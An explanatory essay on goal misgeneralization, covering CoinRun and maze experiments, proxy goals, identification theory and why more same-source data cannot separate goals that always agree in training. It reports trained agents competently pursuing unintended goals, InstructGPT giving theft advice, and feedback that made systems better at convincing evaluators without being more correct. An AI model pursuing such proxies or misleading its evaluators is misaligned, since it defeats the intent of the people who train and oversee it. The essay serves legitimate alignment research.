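# Why more data and parameters need not narrow the goals consistent with training

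## Goals, proxies and the cases that tell them apart

Developers train most modern AI systems by scoring their behaviour and adjusting them towards whatever scores well. The score depends only on what the system does in the situations included in training. If two different goals lead to the same behaviour in all of those situations, a system pursuing either one earns the same score, and its developers may learn which goal it has only when it meets a situation where the two lead to different behaviour. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system that received correct feedback in training competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations.

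Training larger networks on more data has improved AI systems in many respects. Whether it also narrows the goals consistent with training depends a great deal on what the extra data contains. A small video game shows why.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a two-dimensional platform game, as a test for reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a program (the agent) acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards. The agent's character starts at the far left of each level, and a single coin lies at the far right, with obstacles and moving enemies that kill on contact in between. Only the coin brings reward. The game generates each level from a seed number, so it can produce a practically unlimited number of levels.

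Cobbe and colleagues tested how many levels an agent must train on before it can handle new ones, and found that the number was surprisingly large. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000. The best agents trained on a new level in every episode, about two million in all. More data of the same kind therefore made the agents more competent. But the test levels came from the same generator, which placed the coin at the far right, so an agent that headed for the right-hand end would have done as well as one that headed for the coin.

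In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022, first circulated in 2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent from screen pixels on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps, with a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. The coin was always at the right-hand end. To separate the coin from the end of the level, they then put the agent, with no further training, into levels where the coin was at a random reachable spot. The agent still coped with the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

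Training on 100,000 different levels did not prevent this because the coin was at the right-hand end of every level, so heading right never earned the agent less reward than heading for the coin. The levels did vary in layout, which made the agent good at levels it had never seen.

An agent that runs right will hit many coins by accident, which makes it a little hard to measure how completely it ignores them. Langosco and colleagues compared their agent with a hypothetical one that cannot see the coin, and theirs missed the coin somewhat less often. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*. Their trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, against 55.50% for a script that only moves or jumps to the right. They think the difference plausibly comes from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Shah, Varma and colleagues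 (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, used a different training algorithm, ten random seeds and a pool of almost 100 million training levels. Their agents failed in the same way, and earned nearly the same reward when the coin was invisible. Some of these agents may be slightly drawn to the coin, but they got most of their coins by accident.

### What the terms mean

The *training distribution* is the source of the training cases, together with the probability of each kind of case. In CoinRun it is the level generator, which never puts the coin in the middle of a level. The *intended goal* is the goal the designers want the system to pursue during and after training, which in CoinRun is collecting the coin. A *proxy* is another goal that calls for the same or nearly the same behaviour during training, such as reaching the right-hand end of the level. A level with the coin away from the right-hand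 end is a *distinguishing case*, because the two goals call for different behaviour there.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, put this into mathematics. Let θ be a level, π a policy (a rule for choosing actions), R the intended goal and R̃ the proxy, both written as reward functions. V^R(π; θ) is the total reward, with later rewards counting for less, that the policy can expect in that level under R. The level fails to distinguish the goals if

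$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta),$$

that is, if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. Such a level never gives a training signal against pursuing the proxy as well as possible.

Training discourages a proxy goal only if pursuing the proxy sometimes reduces reward, even if the proxy leads to different behavior from the intended goal. Suppose a piece of cheese lies on the only path to a corner of a maze. A mouse that wants the cheese can stop there, while one that wants to reach the corner goes on. Both get the cheese equally soon, so a reward for cheese gives the second mouse no reason to change course.

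In the same scheme, a level is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short of the best possible result on the intended goal by more than a chosen margin C. The share of such levels in training is α. In the original CoinRun experiment, α is zero, so "reach the right-hand end" is a *perfectly correlated proxy*. If training includes any distinguishing levels, the proxy is *imperfectly correlated*. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with some of the coins moved, and those agents went for the coin more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues worry most about the case where α is close to zero but nearly all levels after deployment are distinguishing.

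A goal is *consistent with training* if pursuing it would score as well on the training cases as pursuing the intended goal. Usually many goals are. Shah and colleagues give a toy example with no neural network. An assistant learns to book flights for a customer, Alice, from two of her past choices. It scores each flight by a weighted sum of the cost, the number of stops, and whether the flight is at night. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three, and stops most of all.

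| Trip | Flight Alice took | Flights she turned down |
|---|---|---|
| First | cost 7, non-stop, night | cost 4, one stop, night; cost 8, one stop, day |
| Second | cost 8, non-stop, night | cost 5, one stop, night; cost 7, one stop, day |

The weights 1, −5 and 2 reproduce both choices. On the first trip, they score the flight she took at 9 and the others at 1 and 3. An assistant with these weights will book flights as if Alice enjoyed paying more and travelling at night. Neither trip offered her two non-stop flights. A choice between a cheap daytime non-stop flight and an expensive night one would have ruled these weights out.

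"Goal" here describes behaviour. Shah and colleagues call behaviour consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing that task well, and they require neither an internal representation of the goal nor any desire to achieve it. So "the agent's goal is to move right" is a testable hypothesis about what the agent will do next. Langosco and colleagues tested it with an agent whose training levels each ended in a wall. The agent might have been heading for the wall, so they made it passable. The agent ran on through it in all 114 cases where it got that far.

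The system also outputs an estimate of how much reward is still to come. In the same test, this estimate was highest just before the wall. The actions and the estimate matched different proxies, and neither matched the coin, so it would have been hard to read a single stored goal out of that network.

### What decides between goals that fit equally well

If several goals are consistent with training, something other than the training score must determine which one the system pursues. *Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learning method more likely to reach one solution than another that fits the data equally well. It can come from the network's architecture, the training algorithm or the format of the data. One much-discussed kind is a bias toward solutions that are simple for the network to represent.

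Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, so location could not serve as a proxy. At test time the maze held a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where the way to the gem led through the red line). Nothing in training favoured colour over shape or the reverse. Whether the result counts as misgeneralization depends on what the designer intended, since an agent meant to find yellow objects would be right to choose the gem.

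Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether such networks prefer colour to shape and got mixed results. They found that the original program shrank each image before the agent received it, which made the line vanish about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze without this flaw and trained over 1,000 agents. Most of the first hundred still strongly favoured the yellow gem over a red line. But when a green line replaced the red one, many went for the line, while others, trained identically except for the random seed, went for the gem.

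Their explanation is based on how computers store colour. A yellow pixel has high values in both the red and green channels, so an agent can find a yellow line through either one. Agents that came to rely on the green channel would also respond to a green line, and their apparent preference for shape would really be a preference for green. On black backgrounds, agents offered a red and a green line split roughly evenly between them. The explanation is incomplete, since an agent's choice between those two lines explained only a little over half of the variation in its choice between gem and red line (R² = 0.56). Still, it shows that a network may pick up a feature that a human observer would not think of, and that inductive bias does not always determine the outcome, because chance in the starting weights and the order of levels can also affect it.

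### Incompetence and wrong rewards

A system can also fail in a new situation because its skills don't carry over. Shah and colleagues show both kinds of failure in an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place. When they left its view intact but replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that bot skilfully around the obstacles and collected repeated penalties. Only the second failure is goal misgeneralization, and it was the worse of the two because the agent would have scored around zero by doing nothing.

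Langosco and colleagues make this distinction formally. They compare the probability that an agent pursuing one of a range of goals would have produced an observed path with the probability that an arbitrary rule, with no goal behind it, would have. They call the behavior goal misgeneralization if test reward is low and the first probability is larger. In a small grid world, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the target's former location was goal-directed, and 0.0674 for the wandering of a policy that had only memorized one route. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, so in practice researchers judge competence by eye or by comparison with a baseline.

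A wrongly specified reward is a different problem, in which the system behaves badly but scores well because the scoring is wrong. The CoinRun agent's reward was correct, and the agent scored badly whenever it missed the moved coin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a wrongly specified reward "goal misspecification" and the CoinRun problem "goal misgeneralisation". Its example of misspecification is an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more correct.

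The word "proxy" causes some confusion because many writers use it for the flawed score itself. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026), for instance, uses it for the loss function and data that developers train on in place of their true objective. In goal misgeneralization, a proxy is a goal that nobody wrote down but that the system may learn even though the score was right.

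With real products, it can be hard to tell whether the model learned the wrong goal from correct feedback or the feedback itself was wrong. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues speculate that its training contained few harmful questions, so the goal "be informative" fitted the feedback as well as the intended goal did. But the people who graded its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first. If they would have preferred the harmful answer, the feedback was wrong and this is not a case of goal misgeneralization.

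### What "scale" covers

Shah and colleagues say that greater scale often helps with failures of robustness. They count model size, training data, computation and techniques such as pretraining (a first round of training on a large general corpus) as scale. That is normal usage, but it groups together changes that affect a proxy in quite different ways.

Developers can scale up training in three ways. They can add more cases from the same source, which in CoinRun means more levels from the generator that always puts the coin on the right. They can add parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Cobbe and colleagues found that larger networks did better on new levels, but those levels also had the coin in its usual place. Or they can use a wider source, such as a generator that also puts coins elsewhere or a general corpus that covers situations the narrower training never would.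 Extra computation is not really a fourth way, since developers use it for one of these three or to go over the same cases for longer. If the original source contains no cases that distinguish the goal from its proxy, only a wider source can supply them.

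## Why more data from the same distribution cannot separate two goals that always agree

The claim that only a wider source can supply distinguishing cases rests on a short argument. Take an intended goal and a perfectly correlated proxy, such as the coin and the right-hand end of the level:

1. Training gives evidence for or against a goal only through the cases it contains and the feedback on them.
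2. In every case the training distribution can produce, the intended goal and the proxy call for the same behaviour, so they earn the same feedback.
3. A larger sample from that distribution adds only more cases of this kind.
4. Adding parameters to a network excludes no goal that already fitted the cases.
5. Therefore both goals remain consistent with training, however many cases and parameters the developers add.

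Under this conclusion, inductive bias or chance may still lead the system to the intended goal rather than the proxy. The premise about parameters also allows a larger network to settle on a different one of the goals that fit.

The premise about evidence assumes that feedback depends on what the system does. Developers who could identify a network's goal from its internals, and penalise the wrong one, would have another kind of evidence. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a theorem with the same restriction. They call an AI system honest if it accurately reports its beliefs, even about things its developers cannot observe. They show that no training strategy whose feedback depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback during training is correct. Such a strategy may still produce one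 if the inductive bias happens to be favourable.

### The proof for data

Let R be the intended goal and R̃ the proxy, as before. A training case consists of a situation s and some feedback f. The training distribution fixes how likely each situation is, whichever goal the designers had in mind. If both goals also make the same feedback equally likely in every situation, each case is exactly as probable under one goal as under the other. For n independent cases,

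$$\frac{P(\text{data}\mid \tilde R)}{P(\text{data}\mid R)}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(s_i)\,P(f_i\mid s_i,\tilde R)}{P(s_i)\,P(f_i\mid s_i,R)}=1^n=1.$$

The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the data favour the proxy over the intended goal, is 1 after ten cases and still 1 after a billion. *Beyond Prediction* (2026), a paper on statistical inference, states more generally that if two hypotheses imply the same distribution for one observation, they imply the same distribution for any finite number of independent ones. More observations can therefore separate two hypotheses only if their distributions differ, even slightly.

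The proof works only if both goals match the feedback on everything the agent tries, including its failures. Suppose the proxy gave a small reward for every step to the right as well as the reward at the end. The best run through a CoinRun level might be the same under both rewards, but an agent that died halfway would earn nothing under the real reward and something under this proxy. A learner that saw enough failed runs could tell which reward it was being trained on. CoinRun actually gives a reward only at the end of the level, so "reach the end" matches the feedback on failed runs too.

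By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the data equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Suppose a learner starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the feedback rewards the proxy rather than the intended goal. After a billion cases where the two goals agree, the odds are still 4 to 1. The learner then sees one case where they disagree, and the feedback favours the intended goal. If feedback is right 99% of the time, the probability of this result is 0.99 when the intended goal is the rewarded one and 0.01 when the proxy is. The odds become 4 × 0.01 to 1 × 0.99, or 4 to 99, and the probability that the feedback rewards the proxy drops from 80% to just under 4%.

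Neural networks do not learn by Bayes' rule, so the odds are only a model of what happens in training. *Norms at a Price* (2026) gives a version of the argument that applies more directly. If two policies behave alike in every scored situation, any objective that depends only on that behaviour gives them the same score. The paper adds that every update computed from such data is the same too, which is a bit too strong for real networks. An update also depends on a network's weights, so the same feedback can change two networks differently even if they behave alike, though that difference comes from the networks and not the feedback.

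A system can therefore score very well in training whichever goal it has. In two of the three maze tasks that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used, every training method earned high returns on non-distinguishing levels, where the two goals agree, whatever the share of distinguishing levels in training. Some of the trained agents still pursued the proxy on distinguishing levels, where the goals differ.

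### A linear example

Two unknown numbers are enough to show the whole problem. Suppose a program learns to predict a reward y from x, the agent's progress to the right, and z, its progress towards the coin:

$$y = ax + bz.$$

The intended rule is that only the coin counts, so a = 0 and b = 1. But in every training row x = z, and y equals both of them. The rule then reduces to y = (a + b)x, and the rows fix a + b = 1 and nothing else. All of these solutions fit perfectly:

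| a | b | Prediction when x = 3, z = 3 | Prediction when x = 3, z = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 100 | −99 | 3 | 300 |

A million more rows with x = z would leave every line of this table in place.

A program still has to return one answer, and many return the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest a² + b², which is a = b = 0.5. The algorithm determines this result, since other values of a and b with the same sum fit the data equally well. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a and b to reduce the error, reaches the same answer if both start at zero. Since x = z in every row, each step changes a and b by the same amount, so the difference a − b stays constant. If a starts at 0.6 and b at 0, training ends with a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, which keeps the initial difference of 0.6 in favor of x.

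The minimum-norm solution also depends on the units. If someone records z in units half the size, its numbers double and the solution draws four fifths of the prediction from z instead of half, even though the game hasn't changed.

One row with x ≠ z is enough to determine a and b. If the agent reaches the far right without approaching the coin and earns nothing, then x = 1, z = 0 and y = 0, so a must be 0 and b must be 1.

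### Identification and estimation

Econometricians have studied this problem since the 1940s. They call it identification, a term Tjalling Koopmans introduced in 1949. Manski (2022) recounts in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* that Koopmans separated the difficulties caused by a finite sample from those that would remain for someone who knew the full probability distribution of the observations. *A general theory of identification* (2020) describes statistical inference as the study of how to learn from data, and identification as the study of what anyone can learn from it.

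The linear example has both an estimation problem and an identification problem. If y is noisy, a hundred times as many rows will cut the typical error in the estimate of a + b to about a tenth of its size. More rows will not improve the estimate of a − b, because the data do not identify it.

The same thing happens in surveys. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, report that 67.1% of households responded to the US Current Population Survey in July 2025. Suppose half of the households that answered rent their homes. The share of renters among all households could then be anywhere from about 34%, if none of the households that did not answer rent, to about 66%, if all of them do. Surveying ten times as many households at the same response rate would not narrow that range. Researchers would need a different type of data, such as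 administrative records on the households that did not answer, or an assumption about those households. Dominitz and Manski see no sign that current machine-learning systems will handle such problems better than people do.

*Identification Problems in the Social Sciences* (Manski, 1992) examines prediction for inputs that never occur in the data, the case closest to a moved coin. Models can agree wherever there are data and differ elsewhere, and if the sampling method stays fixed, no amount of data can show which one is right. Assuming that the answer changes smoothly with the input doesn't help much. It implies that the answer for a level with the coin very close to the right-hand end will resemble the answers for the training levels, but it doesn't specify how close the coin must be.

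Researchers can therefore decide only by judging which model is more plausible or by collecting data where the models disagree. When a network trains on cases that fit several goals, its inductive bias replaces the judgement about plausibility, whether or not anyone has examined that bias. The usual rule for such judgements is to prefer the simplest hypothesis, but Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, says he knows of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true.

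A Bayesian learner can always produce an answer, since it starts with a prior, a probability for every hypothesis before it sees the data. But the data leave its beliefs about some quantities exactly as they were, which Poirier (1998) describes in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models* as "no Bayesian free lunch". In the linear example, the difference a − b is one of those quantities if the learner starts with independent normal priors with equal variance for a and b.

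With a different prior, the data can appear to reveal more than the sum a + b, because the prior links the sum to the difference a − b. Suppose the learner's prior has mean 0 for both numbers, with a variance of 1 for a and 4 for b. On finding that a + b = 1, the learner assigns most of the total to b, which it was less sure about, and its best guesses become a = 0.2 and b = 0.8. Its estimate of a − b therefore moves from 0 to −0.6. Once the sum is known, further rows change nothing, and the variance of a stays at 0.8. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives the general rule that, given the part of the model that the data identify, the data add nothing to prior knowledge about the rest.

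*Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (2021) describes models in which the prior links the two parts so tightly that a learner with unlimited data can work out the otherwise unidentified quantity exactly. A learner with good background knowledge about what designers usually want might therefore settle on the coin without ever seeing it moved, but that knowledge would have to come from outside the CoinRun levels.

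Learning theory makes a similar distinction. A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee relates a model's performance on sampled examples to its expected performance under the same loss function and distribution. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out that a model with no estimation or optimization error can still violate an important requirement, because the loss or the distribution may give that requirement too little weight. They therefore count requirements separately from examples, and give each requirement its own data distribution, loss function and acceptable level of loss.

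Their simplest test estimates how much worse a model does on requirements in general than on the ones it trained on. By their formula, estimating this gap to within 0.1 (on a scale where losses run from 0 to 1) with 95% confidence takes about 3,500 new requirements, but only ten examples of each. More examples of the requirements used in training cannot replace the new ones.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

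In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer tries to infer what reward an agent is pursuing from its actions. *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* credits Stuart Russell with noticing in 1998 that the problem has no unique answer. Even perfect information about the agent's best behaviour may leave several rewards possible.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates the harmless reasons why an observer may be unable to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour from the serious one. The harmless kind is *representational unidentifiability*. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four places lead to the same behaviour as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 in every possible environment, because only the units and the starting point differ. This class also includes the problem that an agent with no preferences could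 behave in any way, so the observer can never exclude that explanation. The serious kind, *experimental unidentifiability*, arises when two rewards both fit the behaviour in the environments observed so far but would lead to different behaviour in some other environment. This kind matters for goal misgeneralization, since two goals that agreed in every possible environment would never lead to different behaviour after deployment.

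In one example, an agent in a small walled grid always takes a shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like another square, y, a little, and pass through y whenever a shortest path to x allows it. An observer could watch the agent in this grid indefinitely without learning which is true. When the observer moves the walls, the agent's behavior reveals that it does value y, and that it will go to y instead of x if x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

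The mathematics makes it plain why repetition fails. Let K(E, π) be the set of rewards for which policy π is optimal in environment E. After several experiments, the rewards still possible are those in all of the sets, so the observer takes their intersection. Watching the same optimal policy in the same environment again gives

$$K(E,\pi)\cap K(E,\pi)=K(E,\pi),$$

which excludes nothing. A new environment contributes a different set, and the intersection can shrink.

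In Amin and Singh's simulations, one square of a 10 × 10 grid was worth 10, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. They tried 100 environments, one at a time, with ten settings of a standard method for choosing among the rewards that fit. Even the best combination of environment and setting got some square's reward wrong by more than 5.

An observer who can redesign the environment at will does far better. The observer can offer the agent direct choices between many pairs of squares at a time, which halves the list of candidates for the best square with each experiment, and can find the worst square in the same way. The observer then has the agent choose between each remaining square and a gamble on the best and worst squares, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. The number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of squares and ε is the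 permitted error. For 100 squares and an error of 1% of the full range, about 20 environments are enough. Amin and Singh admit that such control over an agent's surroundings is unrealistic, and also give a method for choosing from a limited set of environments.

Later work also relies on variety. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses several tasks to resolve the ambiguity. *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that, for agents whose choices are random in a certain way, an observer can recover the reward, up to a constant, from sufficiently different environments. Watching the agent act with two different degrees of patience about future rewards can also be enough.

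Langosco and colleagues draw the parallel with their own agents, which did not encounter situations that separate the two goals until test time. They also connect it with what D'Amour and colleagues call underspecification, where a network could learn many different patterns that explain the training data equally well. One difference is that an observer who cannot decide between two rewards can report both, while a training run produces a single network that will behave in some particular way when the coin moves.

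### More data points than parameters

One objection is that each data point constrains the network's parameters, much as an equation constrains its unknowns. If there are more data points than parameters, the data should determine every parameter, so only one goal would be consistent with training.

This would be right if the constraints were independent. In the linear example, a million rows constrain two parameters, but every row is a multiple of the same equation:

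$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\\3&3\\\vdots&\vdots\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}a\\b\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\\3\\\vdots\end{pmatrix}.$$

The number of independent equations is the rank of the matrix, which here is 1. With two parameters, that leaves one direction free, so adding any amount to a and subtracting the same amount from b changes no prediction in training. Adding any number of rows with x = z leaves the rank at 1, but a single row with x ≠ z raises it to 2. Likewise, every ordinary CoinRun level constrains a network's weights, but weights that make the agent head for the coin and weights that make it head right can both satisfy all of those constraints.

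A better version of the objection is that developers who could choose the data freely could probably find a set that produced almost any network they wanted, including one with the intended goal. That may well be true, but it depends on choosing different data, which they need to do according to the argument.

Even when the data do pin every parameter down, they may not have separated the goals. Manski discusses what happens when one input is a function of another. Suppose z is always x², so the two inputs still never vary independently. The rows x = 1, z = 1, y = 1 and x = 2, z = 4, y = 4 now give two independent equations, and the only solution is a = 0, b = 1. It looks as if the data have shown that the reward depends on z. But the assumption that y is a weighted sum of x and z did much of the work. If the program may also use x² directly, so that

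$$y = ax + bz + cx^2,$$

the data fix only a = 0 and b + c = 1. The reward might depend entirely on z or entirely on the square of x, and the earlier answer was unique only because the model had no way to express the rival. A network that can learn to run right through a CoinRun level is obviously able to express "run right".

### What more data does rule out

Another objection, which is correct, is that extra data does exclude wrong goals even when it comes from the same source. The flight-booking example from Shah and colleagues shows this. The mistaken weights of 1, −5 and 2 (for cost, stops and night flights) fitted Alice's first two choices. Suppose a third trip offers a non-stop day flight for 4 and a one-stop night flight for 8, and Alice takes the non-stop flight. This choice excludes the mistaken weights, because they score the non-stop flight at 4 and the one she rejected at 5.

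Now suppose that every trip Alice books is like these three, with a single non-stop flight that is always a good enough deal for her to take. An assistant that only minimizes stops will match all her choices. More trips like these will rule out many other weights, but not this rule. A trip with a non-stop day flight for 9 and a one-stop day flight for 3 would rule it out, because Alice's true weights give those flights −9 and −8, so she would choose the one-stop flight.

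The narrowing stops at a definite place. Let p be the probability that a case drawn from the training distribution is one where some wrong goal calls for different behaviour from the intended goal. The chance that n independent cases include no such disagreement is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If a goal disagrees with the intended one with probability p = 1% in each training case, the chance of seeing no disagreement in a thousand independent cases is about 1 in 23,000. For any p above zero, this chance shrinks towards zero as the number of cases grows, though that doesn't show how strongly training responds to a very rare disagreement. If p is zero, the chance is 1 however many cases there are. So with unlimited data and reliable feedback, the goals that remain are exactly those that agree with the intended goal in every training case, except perhaps in cases whose total probability is zero. In CoinRun,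 "reach the right-hand end" and "reach the final wall" both have p = 0, because they always agree with the intended goal in training.

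## When the proxy sometimes fails in training

A proxy may occasionally fail in training data messier than CoinRun's. If the CoinRun generator misplaced one coin in a million, a large enough sample would include levels where "reach the right-hand end" fails. The amount of data needed to favour the intended goal depends on α, the share of cases that distinguish it from the proxy, and on how strongly training responds to those cases.

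### Counting distinguishing cases

As a benchmark, suppose an ideal Bayesian learner starts with odds of 2²⁰ to 1, about a million to one, against the intended goal, to represent a strong inductive bias towards the proxy. Suppose too that 10% of the feedback is wrong, at random. In a distinguishing case, feedback that favours the intended goal is nine times as likely if that goal is the rewarded one (0.9 against 0.1), so it shifts the odds towards that goal by a factor of nine. Wrong feedback shifts them back by the same factor.

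The sum is easier in bits. One bit of evidence halves the odds against the intended goal, so the learner needs 20 bits to reach even odds. A factor of nine is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. On average, a distinguishing case therefore contributes

$$0.9\times 3.17-0.1\times 3.17=2.54\text{ bits},$$

and 20 divided by 2.54 is about 8. If one training case in a million is distinguishing, the learner needs about 8 million cases to meet eight of them. If α is zero, no number of cases is enough.

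For a learner that starts B bits against the intended goal and receives wrong feedback at a rate η, the number of training cases needed is roughly

$$n\approx\frac{B}{\alpha\,d},\qquad d=(1-2\eta)\log_2\frac{1-\eta}{\eta},$$

where d is the average evidence from one distinguishing case. The table uses B = 20.

| Wrong feedback | Bits per distinguishing case | Distinguishing cases needed | All cases needed at α = one in a million |
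|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.50 | 3 | 3 million |
| 10% | 2.54 | 8 | 8 million |
| 30% | 0.49 | 41 | 41 million |
| 45% | 0.03 | 691 | 691 million |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough | no number is enough |

These are averages, and with so few cases luck matters. If the feedback is right in all eight, the odds become 41 to 1 in favour of the intended goal. If it is wrong once, the odds are still about 2 to 1 against that goal. A sample of 8 million also has about a 10% chance of containing four or fewer distinguishing cases, and even if the feedback is right in all four, the odds remain 160 to 1 against.

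The rarity of distinguishing cases matters much more than bias in this formula. Squaring the prior odds, from a million to one to a trillion to one, only doubles the number of cases needed, while making distinguishing cases ten times rarer multiplies it by ten. Once the learner reaches even odds, it becomes confident quickly, since another 8 million cases would bring the odds to about a million to one in favour of the intended goal. Developers who could write eight distinguishing cases themselves could use those in place of the 8 million.

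The calculation assumes that every case is new, but Langosco and colleagues used a fixed pool of 100,000 levels. If one level in a million had a misplaced coin, a pool of that size would have about a 10% chance of containing one. If it contained none, an agent could train on it indefinitely without meeting a level that distinguished the proxy from the intended goal.

### Why training can tolerate a proxy that fails

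The Bayesian learner adds up evidence, so even a tiny amount per case eventually outweighs any prior. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a policy to get a high average reward, and adding more cases of the same kind does not increase the average loss from pursuing the proxy. Suppose an agent that pursues the proxy loses one point on one level in every million. Its average reward is a millionth of a point below the best possible, whether it trains on a million levels or a trillion.

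Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a theorem about such small losses. They scale rewards so that the total return in a level is between 0 and 1, and assume that training finds some policy whose average return is within ε, the optimisation tolerance, of the best possible. They allow for this tolerance because training uses finite computation and rarely finds an exactly optimal policy. They show in Theorem 1 that if α is no larger than ε, at least one policy within the tolerance pursues the proxy optimally and does badly after deployment.

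The proof constructs such a policy. In levels where the goals agree, the policy does whatever is best for the proxy, which is also best for the intended goal, so it loses nothing. In distinguishing levels, it again does what is best for the proxy, and there it falls short on the intended goal by more than the margin C. It can't lose more than 1 in any level, because returns lie between 0 and 1. If β is the share of distinguishing levels after deployment, then

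$$\text{average loss in training}\le\alpha\le\varepsilon,\qquad \text{average loss after deployment}>\beta C.$$

With α = 1%, ε = 2%, β = 90% and C = 0.5, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.45 after deployment.

The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. A policy that pursues the intended goal is also within the tolerance, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they don't model the inductive bias that would determine which policy training produces. A policy that pursues the proxy can also stay within the tolerance when α exceeds ε, because the proof allows for the worst case, in which the policy loses everything in a distinguishing level. If the policy loses only 0.2 on average in those levels, it stays within the tolerance until α reaches five times ε. Training can therefore fail to rule out proxies that fail often but lose little each time, as well as those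 that fail rarely.

More data can still help if it brings training closer to the optimum, which means lowering ε. But nobody has directly measured ε for a large training run, so developers can't use the theorem to determine what share of distinguishing cases would be enough and need experiments instead.

### Three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three small maze games and varied α from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. In ordinary training, each round of updates used a new batch of levels from the same fixed distribution, so longer training also meant more levels. They tested each agent on 256 distinguishing levels.

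| Maze | Intended goal | Proxy | Distinguishing level | Share needed in ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | reach the cheese | reach the top-left corner | cheese away from the corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | cheese and dish apart | about 1% |
| Keys and chests | open chests | collect keys | many keys, few chests | about 10% |

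Below these shares, the agents earned little of the intended reward on distinguishing levels but would have scored highly on the proxy, so their low reward came from the goal they pursued, not from a lack of skill.

The thresholds are far higher than in the Bayesian benchmark. In the dish maze, agents still pursued the proxy after 200 million steps with α at 0.1%. If each level took 500 steps, they would have seen 400,000 levels, including 400 distinguishing ones. The Bayesian learner needed only eight distinguishing cases, even with prior odds of a million to one against the intended goal and a tenth of the feedback wrong. Agents trained with gradient-based methods evidently learn much less from each distinguishing case.

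Longer training helped somewhat. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended ordinary training to 1,500 million steps in the dish maze, where it had worked best. At α = 0.1%, the agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing. At lower values of α, additional training had diminishing returns. There, 1,500 million steps of ordinary training did not match what the paper's alternative methods mostly achieved within 200 million steps by having an adversary choose the levels. The experiment used three random seeds and only this maze.

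The failure at lower α could be due to a shortage of distinguishing levels rather than a hard limit. If levels take equally long, a run of 1,500 million steps at α = 0.01% contains about as many distinguishing levels as 150 million steps at 0.1%. Agents trained for 200 million steps at 0.1% still misgeneralized, so there is no reason to expect the longer run at 0.01% to succeed. The result leaves open whether 15 billion steps would have been enough.

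The threshold also depends on how the game presents the two objects. In the dish maze, the agent receives its view as a stack of grids, and the standard version marks the cheese in one grid and the dish in six. This repetition gives the network a slight bias towards the dish. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues marked the dish in only one grid, ordinary training became somewhat robust even at small α, and each added grid made the agent more prone to follow the dish. The extra grids add no information about which object brings the reward, but like the prior odds in the Bayesian example, they change how many distinguishing cases training needs.

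An agent can also learn the intended goal in some places and the proxy in others. Abdel Sadek and colleagues placed the cheese at 122 positions in one maze layout and tested trained agents on each. Agents trained with a larger α succeeded at more positions. An average score on distinguishing levels can therefore fail to show that an agent finds the cheese in part of the maze and heads for the corner when the cheese is anywhere else.

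### Moved coins and a growing goal region

Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of CoinRun training levels, which made the agents much more likely to go for the coin. Higher shares helped more. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe this result as preventing goal misgeneralization, which is a little stronger than the original claim. Neither group tested CoinRun with a share between zero and 2%, so a share well below 2% could be enough.

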